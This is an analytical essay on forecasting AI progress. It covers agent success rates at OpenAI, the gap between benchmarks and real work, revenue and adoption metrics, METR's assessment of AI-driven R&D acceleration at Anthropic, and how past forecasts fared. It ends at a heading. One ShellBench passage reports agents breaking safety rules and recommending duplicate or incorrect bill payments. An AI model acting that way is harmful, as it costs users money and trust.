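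Releases are an imperfect measure too, because a team that publishes a new version every month may put more into each one without raising the count. Still, a forecaster who extrapolates coding activity will probably predict too many new products unless AI also speeds up the other steps in releasing a product.

OpenAI's researchers may be running into the same limit. OpenAI says they ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with heavier use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but the researchers also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

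### How often agents finish real research tasks

A company can also check how often its agents succeed at the tasks its staff give them. OpenAI first published such figures in September 2026, covering January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed to do it. Success rates generally rose, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

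The November series counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, and EconoTimes notes that OpenAI had updated its method. A forecaster therefore shouldn't join the two series into one line. The new one shows large gains:

| Estimated human time | March | October | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for running models. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for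 building the environments in which models train.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. Its own data suggest that such changes might have raised the overall success rate. Technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, were among the uses that grew most between January and August. For example, if half the tasks were monitoring and half were writing code for running models, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents.

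But researchers were also delegating longer and more ambitious tasks over the same period, which would hide some of the improvement. Trying an agent takes little effort, and by mid-October over two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four at once. Someone who gives each of four agents a task it will probably fail may be satisfied if one succeeds. A low success rate can therefore result from ambitious requests as much as from weak agents.

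The reported success rate also depends on the classifier. For the September series, OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. If 40 sessions out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear sessions may well be the open-ended ones, where success is hard to define.

### Are the benchmark charts wrong by a factor of 33?

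In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue against forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The usual way to estimate a new model's horizon is to convert its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Naam's count, this gives task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap is over 100-fold for the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

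A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, real work would stay 20 months behind the benchmark if the gap remained constant. That would be an important correction to many forecasts, but it wouldn't change their general shape. To dispute that shape, Naam also needs his claim that the gap is widening, which he bases on slow growth at OpenAI between June and October.

That claim depends a lot on the 80% threshold. We can fit METR's logistic curve to the two bands in OpenAI's November data, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints):

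| Horizon at OpenAI | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same success rates imply fast growth at the 50% threshold and slow growth at the 80% threshold. The calculation is rough because only two points determine the curve and the 80% values are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is probably partly luck, since he also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. But a doubling every five months at 50% success is hard to reconcile with the view that progress is far slower on real tasks than on benchmarks.

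The 80% threshold is also fragile when the tasks come from real conversations. Researchers sometimes ask for things that are ambiguous or impossible, and tools break. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if 20% are impossible, it has to succeed at all of them. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, so a model can have a much longer 80% horizon on a benchmark than in real conversations, even if it is equally good at feasible tasks in both. Naam's upward adjustment is meant to account for this, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions.

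Another part of the gap may come from whose time is being measured. METR's task lengths are based on how long skilled people who are new to a project take. In its original time-horizon study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, correcting for this would shrink the 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam acknowledges the problem but argues that familiarity with a project makes at most a tenfold difference and that the gaps are larger than that. If the classifier instead estimates how long a newcomer would need, no correction is needed.

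The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain, because the 33-fold figure uses an extrapolated horizon. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI, and it probably understates the gap because OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October.

METR and the AI Futures Project don't dispute that a gap exists, and Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* warned of a significant difference between benchmark times and real ones. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is widening.

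### Revenue and spending

Revenue is useful evidence because customers are spending their own money. It can still be easy to misread, because AI companies often publish annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. If a company earns $1 billion in January and grows by 10% a month, it takes in $21 billion over the year, but its annualised revenue in December is $34 billion. Both figures are correct, but a chart that switches from the first measure to the second shows a jump that didn't happen. Companies may also differ in whether they count the share of sales kept by a cloud provider that resells their models.

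Companies have reasons to publish whichever figure looks better, especially when they are raising money. Revenue also reflects buyers' expectations. A firm that buys 10,000 subscriptions as an experiment adds to this year's revenue, and if the experiment fails, revenue may not fall until the contract ends next year.

OpenAI's figures for its own staff show that spending can rise sharply without indicating much about results. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, about $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. OpenAI attributes the latest rise to several factors, including more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and their harnesses behave, according to EconoTimes. Nobody at OpenAI pays list price, so these amounts measure usage more than willingness to pay.

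The definition of even a simple usage count can change from one published figure to the next. In August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-days for every human workday. In October, it ran 5.7 agent-days per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. If researchers work five days out of seven, the October figure is about 8 per workday, so plotting 3.1 and 5.7 on one chart would understate the growth.

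### Adoption

Adoption surveys measure whether firms use AI at all. In its business survey, the US Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, but later asked about use in any business function. More firms can say yes to the broader question, so a forecaster should start a new series where the wording changes.

An adoption rate counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has automated its accounts. The rate also depends on whether firms are weighted by employment. If only the 10 largest of 100 firms use AI, and they employ 60% of the workers, adoption is 10% by number of firms and 60% by employment. Both rates will level off as they approach 100%, even if firms keep finding new uses for AI.

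Adoption can lag well behind test results. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why AI hadn't automated more work if it could already do many hour-long tasks. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still spend part of their day on them. Firms may be slow to adopt the models, or tests may overstate what the models can do. A forecaster can't tell which from low adoption alone. The difference matters because adoption may catch up without better models if slow firms are the cause.

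### How much of the work does AI do?

Some AI companies publish the share of their code that AI writes. This share can rise a lot while people write as much code as before. Suppose developers write 1,000 lines a week and AI adds 4,000, so AI writes 80% of the code. If AI then adds 9,000 lines a week, its share rises to 90%. The total has doubled, but the company may not have twice as much useful software. Companies can also measure the share differently, by counting lines, characters or whole changes, and by including or leaving out code that someone later rewrites.

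OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" by September 2026 has a similar weakness, because the company set the goal, defined it and did the measuring. Its definition requires a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate or a limit on how much help the system may have.

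Asking researchers where their ideas came from is a more direct way to gauge AI's contribution to research. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas together with Codex. One credited it with key insights, while another had the main idea but couldn't get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few employees' recollections about their own company's product, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but test scores would not have shown the change.

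Indicators that nobody is trying to improve may be more trustworthy. At OpenAI, traffic has fallen in an internal support channel where researchers posted technical questions. Attendance also declined at troubleshooting office hours held by several teams, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that is now handling these questions. The declines suggest that agents have taken over a real part of someone's job, though they are little guide to how fast research is going.

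### Tests made from paid work

Some benchmarks use tasks that people were paid to do, or close imitations of them. These tasks are more realistic than exam questions, and anyone can run the benchmarks on a new model without waiting for firms to adopt it.

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing reports and making spreadsheets. Experts compare the results with a professional's work without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, and a project counts as completed if a reasonable client would accept the result. When both tests came out in autumn 2025, the best models matched or beat the professional on just under half of GDPval's tasks, but the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, compared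 with about seven for GDPval's tasks, and involved more design and multimedia work. A forecaster who had seen only GDPval would have thought AI was much closer to doing paid work than one who had seen only the Remote Labor Index.

GDPval results have since become harder to interpret in absolute terms. In the leaderboard data that Zhu analysed, they are Elo ratings from head-to-head comparisons, so a leading model can gain points without its work being good enough to sell. Zhu found no separate ability behind the work-related benchmarks, which limits how much more a forecaster can learn from them. Zhu didn't test whether any of them predict economic effects.

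ShellBench, released in November 2026, draws on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with AI agents. It tests agents on personal errands that involve emails, calendars, receipts and sometimes phishing attempts. The leading models failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. An agent with an independent 75% chance of success on each run would succeed in all three only 42% of the time, so an agent can have a respectable average score and still be too inconsistent to rely on.

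ShellBench also checks for harm that a pass-or-fail score would miss. About 10% of attempts that got the right result still broke at least one safety rule. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. A person who has to check every payment saves much less time than the success rate suggests.

The harness affects these results as much as it affects ordinary benchmark scores. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. The researchers didn't test the companies' own consumer products, which most people would use for such errands.

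## Can a metric show that progress is speeding up?

To show that progress is speeding up, a metric has to rise faster than it did before. A speed-up matters to forecasters because doubling the pace halves the time left to reach any threshold. But errors in either growth rate affect the comparison between them, and several things can look like a speed-up when there isn't one.

### What can look like a speed-up

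A time horizon that grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 hours in successive years gains one hour, then two, then four. This growth curves upwards on a chart in hours but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. People who say that time horizons are accelerating usually mean that the doubling time is getting shorter, which is a stronger claim than saying that the yearly gains are growing. For an index with no natural units, there may be no way to tell which scale is right.

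Errors at the end of a series matter most. Suppose five models are released four months apart, with true horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. If a tester overestimates the last one at 32 hours, the doubling time fitted to all five falls from 4 months to 3.3. Doubling the estimate for the middle model instead wouldn't change the fitted doubling time. METR's intervals for recent models are wide enough for an error of this size.

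Release dates can also make progress seem to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose a company finishes two models a year apart, and the second scores 10 points higher than the first. If the company holds the first back for six months and the second for only two, the public sees 10 points of progress in eight months. That is a rate of 15 points a year, though the company's models actually improved at a rate of 10.

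### One table, three doubling times

METR's January 2026 table of time horizons shows how much the trend depends on the starting date. The last column extends each trend for a year from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
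| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

Later starting dates give faster growth, as we would expect if progress had sped up. But the three estimates aren't independent, because every row includes the models released since 2024. The 89-day figure is also based on the fewest models, including those whose horizons METR can measure least precisely. METR's correction in March lowered recent horizons more than earlier ones, which would make the recent trend somewhat slower.

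A forecaster who tries several starting dates and keeps the most striking result will tend to find acceleration even in noise. It is safer to choose the date for a reason that doesn't depend on the series, such as the arrival of the first reasoning models in late 2024. Even then, whatever caused the acceleration might not last. If horizons grew quickly because developers were moving compute into reinforcement learning from a low base, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget.

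### How to detect a break

The simplest test compares a straight line with a line that bends at some date T:

straight: y = a + b × t

bent: y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here y is the metric (or its logarithm), t is time, T is when the growth rate changes, b is the old rate and b + c is the new one. A computer tries many values of T and keeps the one with the smallest errors. The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, since it can set c to zero, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the growth rate changed. Cross-validation is a fairer test, in which the analyst hides some of the data, fits both lines to the rest, and checks which predicts the hidden points better.

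Epoch AI applied this kind of test to four metrics. It fitted eight curves to each metric, from a constant rate of progress to much faster growth, using four versions of the data. One version included only models that beat every earlier release, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the record a value on every day, either holding it flat between releases or drawing a line from one record to the next. Drawing a line keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Three of the four metrics showed acceleration, and the broad conclusions were the same for every version of the data.

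Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before (about 15 points a year, up from about 8). Publicly released models show little sign of a second acceleration. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The index rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year, which is too close to the earlier estimates to show a new acceleration.

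Progress on particular skills can still depart from the general trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the newest models were above its earlier trend for cyber tasks. It also estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, or about 128 days. That is close to the figure in the middle row of METR's table, although the table uses 50% horizons.

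A break in slope is also easy to confuse with a one-off jump. If a company's models score 130, 135 and 140 at six-month intervals and the next one scores 150, the pace may have doubled, or a single advance may have added five points. The model after that should score 160 in the first case and 155 in the second. Forecasters can't tell which happened until that model is scored, and even then an error of a few points could leave them unsure.

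### METR's study inside Anthropic

Outsiders usually can't study a company's models until it releases them, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR study unreleased ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about 15 interviews, and METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

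Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and records of how much code people had merged. It refused a few requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't check the scores by running its own tests.

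METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models therefore made about as much progress in one year as they would have made in two years at the old rate.

The internal models strengthen the case that the slope changed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The internal models make the single-jump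 argument hard to defend, and they raised the estimate from the roughly 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which affects how far apart two scores lie on the scale. METR tried other assumptions, and most fitted the data about equally well.

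| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The overall judgment compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and applies only to well-specified tasks. Not everyone on the team agreed with the judgment, which draws on evidence that METR couldn't publish. The range matters a lot for forecasts, because progress that would have taken two years at the old rate takes about 18 months at 1.3 times that rate, a year at twice that rate, and eight months at three times.

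### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A benchmark index can't show why models are improving faster. METR was confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it called this substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate.

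Staff reports are consistent with a large effect but don't establish its size. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it wouldn't mean that models improve 12 times faster. If people's own work took up 55% of the time behind each advance, and training runs and other fixed delays took up the rest, speeding up the work 12-fold would only double the pace of progress.

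Another estimate is based on the amount of code written. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, applied several standard economic models, and concluded that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's assumption about the code seems the weakest part of the estimate, because AI systems can easily write longer code than people would.

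AI help may also have mattered less at the start of the acceleration than it does now. Anthropic staff reported that Claude Opus 4.6 roughly doubled their productivity and that Mythos Preview raised it about fourfold. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts that the true gains were that large and argues that AI help was probably not enough to explain Mythos's jump in capability. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

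### Did Anthropic only catch up?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). In Epoch AI's public data, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled. Progress in the best available models from any company sped up only once, whereas two industry-wide accelerations would have made it about four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic may therefore have made the same one-time change as OpenAI about a year later, by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

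METR's evidence only partly settles the question. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, but nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a lasting change, because OpenAI's faster pace continued after 2024. A growth rate that keeps rising as AI takes over more of the research would be better evidence for METR's view. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, reports signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. If AI is the main cause, other companies with similar agents should also see a second acceleration. The public frontier hadn't shown one by September 2026, though unreleased models might.

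A slow baseline could also exaggerate the ratio. If a company's models now gain 19 points a year, up from 10, the ratio is 1.9. But if the 10 reflects an unusually slow period and the normal rate was 13, the ratio is about 1.5. METR lists a slow baseline among the reasons it might be overstating the acceleration. It also offers two explanations for why the ratio falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would make the comparison with other companies less useful.

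AECI also concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. METR accepts this, so it limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. But it adds that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, so the index could be wrong in either direction.

Another objection is that the company may simply be putting more into research, by hiring more people and running more experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. But the old rate of progress already depended on steady growth in staff and computing power, so these inputs would have to grow faster than before, or become more productive, to explain acceleration. METR's finding on training compute rules out faster growth in that input, but it doesn't by itself rule out faster growth in staff or in compute for experiments.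 The share of the speed-up left for these depends on METR's rough figure of 80% for AI.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where the redactions affected its report's conclusions, but not what they hid. It writes that the public must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help other companies go faster.

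The public evidence that Anthropic's models have improved faster on benchmarks is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI is the main cause. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Two growth rates, one before October 2025 and one after, can't show whether the acceleration will compound.

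### When the ratio becomes a safety threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models, includes a threshold for such acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to compute or other inputs.

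In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". For a forecaster, 1.97 is practically the same as 2, since two years of progress at the old rate would take 12.2 months instead of 12. Under the policy, however, that difference can decide whether the company has crossed its threshold.

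METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

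These judgments depend on the baseline. METR compared recent growth with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI's help. If scores now grow by 19 points a year, an earlier average of 10 points a year gives a ratio of 1.9 by METR's method. The policy's ratio would be about 1.6 if the fastest sustained rate was 12 points a year. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, which AECI covers only in part.

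Waiting until the ratio is clearly above 2 means recognizing the speedup late. Suppose that growth doubles from 10 points a year to 20 and that each score could be off by 3 points. After three months, the models are only 2.5 points ahead of the old trend, which could be noise. After nine months they are 7.5 points ahead, but by then they have made as much progress as they would have made in 18 months at the old rate. Counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one reduces this delay, but it relies more on the company's judgment.

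A probability would be more informative than a yes or no. If we take METR's interval for AECI at face value, there is very roughly a 40% chance that scores are growing more than twice as fast as before. A policy could require stronger precautions once that chance passed a set level, such as 20%, instead of waiting for the central estimate of the growth ratio to reach 2. The company would still need to fix the baseline, the version of the index and the set of models in advance, because each can change whether the ratio exceeds 2.

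The ratio would also need outside checks, since the company calculates it from its own data and has to act on the result. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later said the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. McCandlish has promised an analysis from Anthropic of where it stands against the policy. Anyone forecasting when Anthropic will declare the threshold met has to predict how the company will interpret ambiguous data, as well as how fast its models will improve.

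## How well have forecasts built on metrics come out?

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of competition problems and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions, while the other two test vision. The first results came in a year later:

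| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had expected the best MATH score to reach 52% in June 2025, and it nearly did so three years early. But the jump came from a single system, Google's Minerva, whose results came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

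Steinhardt then started publishing his own forecasts. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score rose to 69.6% by June 2023, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's participants again missed badly on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt thought that combining two published methods would already give about 74%.

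Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events in general, also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

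| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology can't explain these results.

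Forecasts based on metrics can go wrong in three ways. The metric can change in a way forecasters didn't expect, as MATH did. The metric can change as expected while the outcome it was used to predict doesn't. Or the wording of the question can make the answer depend on something other than AI progress.

### Better on benchmarks than on revenue

Forecasters did better on benchmarks in a survey about the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, collected answers from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

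| Metric | Value at the time | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

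Some participants also gave 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these contained the outcome, so they were about the right width. For revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the outcome.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because of when people answered. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that people who responded before OpenAI announced its o3 model gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 had passed by the end of 2024. Later participants gave higher forecasts, but they were extrapolating from the 24% score OpenAI had reported for o3. Epoch AI's tests determined the outcome, and o3 had scored at most about 19% on them.

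The forecasters were too optimistic only about SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had capped the scores, but OpenAI's later audit implies that a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The forecast of 88% was therefore probably too high for such a model to reach.

About half of the error on revenue came from an outdated starting point. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the companies' total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to $6.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was actually 4.8-fold.

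### Expert panels on 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

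This apparent five years of progress in a few weeks comes from a small test. A reader points out in a comment under the post that the score represents five problems out of 15. With so few problems, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 58%. The benchmark's problems also change every quarter, so this set may have been easier than later ones. The Institute will still count at least 33% as the outcome, because the question asks for the best score on any set.

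In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. A METR chart that Naam reproduced later puts the same model at four hours, above all three medians, so whether the panel has already proved too cautious depends on which version of the chart is used.

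The experts' longer-range answer is harder to defend. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from their other median, 3.4 hours, to eight hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two medians imply a doubling time of roughly three years. That same spring, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the actual doubling time at 4.2 months. Medians from separate questions don't have to fit a single trajectory, but few of the experts can have simply extended the trend.

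### How trend lines have done

Extending the current trend would have been a reasonable way to forecast in the 2022 tournament. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that did this, or even one that assumed no change. The median of all the forecasts did better than most individuals but didn't clearly beat the trend formula either. However, the questions favored these formulas, because many of the 38 that resolved were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

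METR's time horizons are a harder test. When METR published its trend in March 2025, the headline doubling time was seven months, but the data since 2024 suggested about four. The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with a horizon of about an hour:

| Model | Months later | Forecast at 7 months | Forecast at 4 months | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
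| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 3.6 hours (2–8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (3–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 3.1 hours | 7.3 hours | 12 hours (5–66) |

The forecast from the long-run trend fell below all three intervals, while the four-month forecast stayed within them. METR's later correction lowers the first two measurements by up to 20%, which brings them closer to the four-month forecast. A forecaster who chose the long-run trend because it had more data would have done worse than one who chose the faster trend.

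Ho and colleagues ran a similar check on the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A straight line fitted to the data available in September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They chose that date as the worst case because reasoning models were about to arrive. Every model that later set a new record was a reasoning model.

They also forecast growth of 0.55 raw units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points on the published index. From GPT-5's score of 150, that growth would bring the best model to about 164 after 13 months, with a range of 162 to 167. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, at the top of the range. This check is approximate because the index has changed editions since.

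Their forecast for October 2028 is 4.4 raw units, which they translate into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 weeks at 40 hours each. Anyone checking the forecast in 2028 will first have to decide how many hours count as a week.

Ho and colleagues tested an automatic detector of breaks in a trend, which could alert forecasters to switch to a new one. On simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. On the real data, it measured the 2024 acceleration at 1.95-fold, just below the twofold threshold for an alarm.

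### The grade for *AI 2027*

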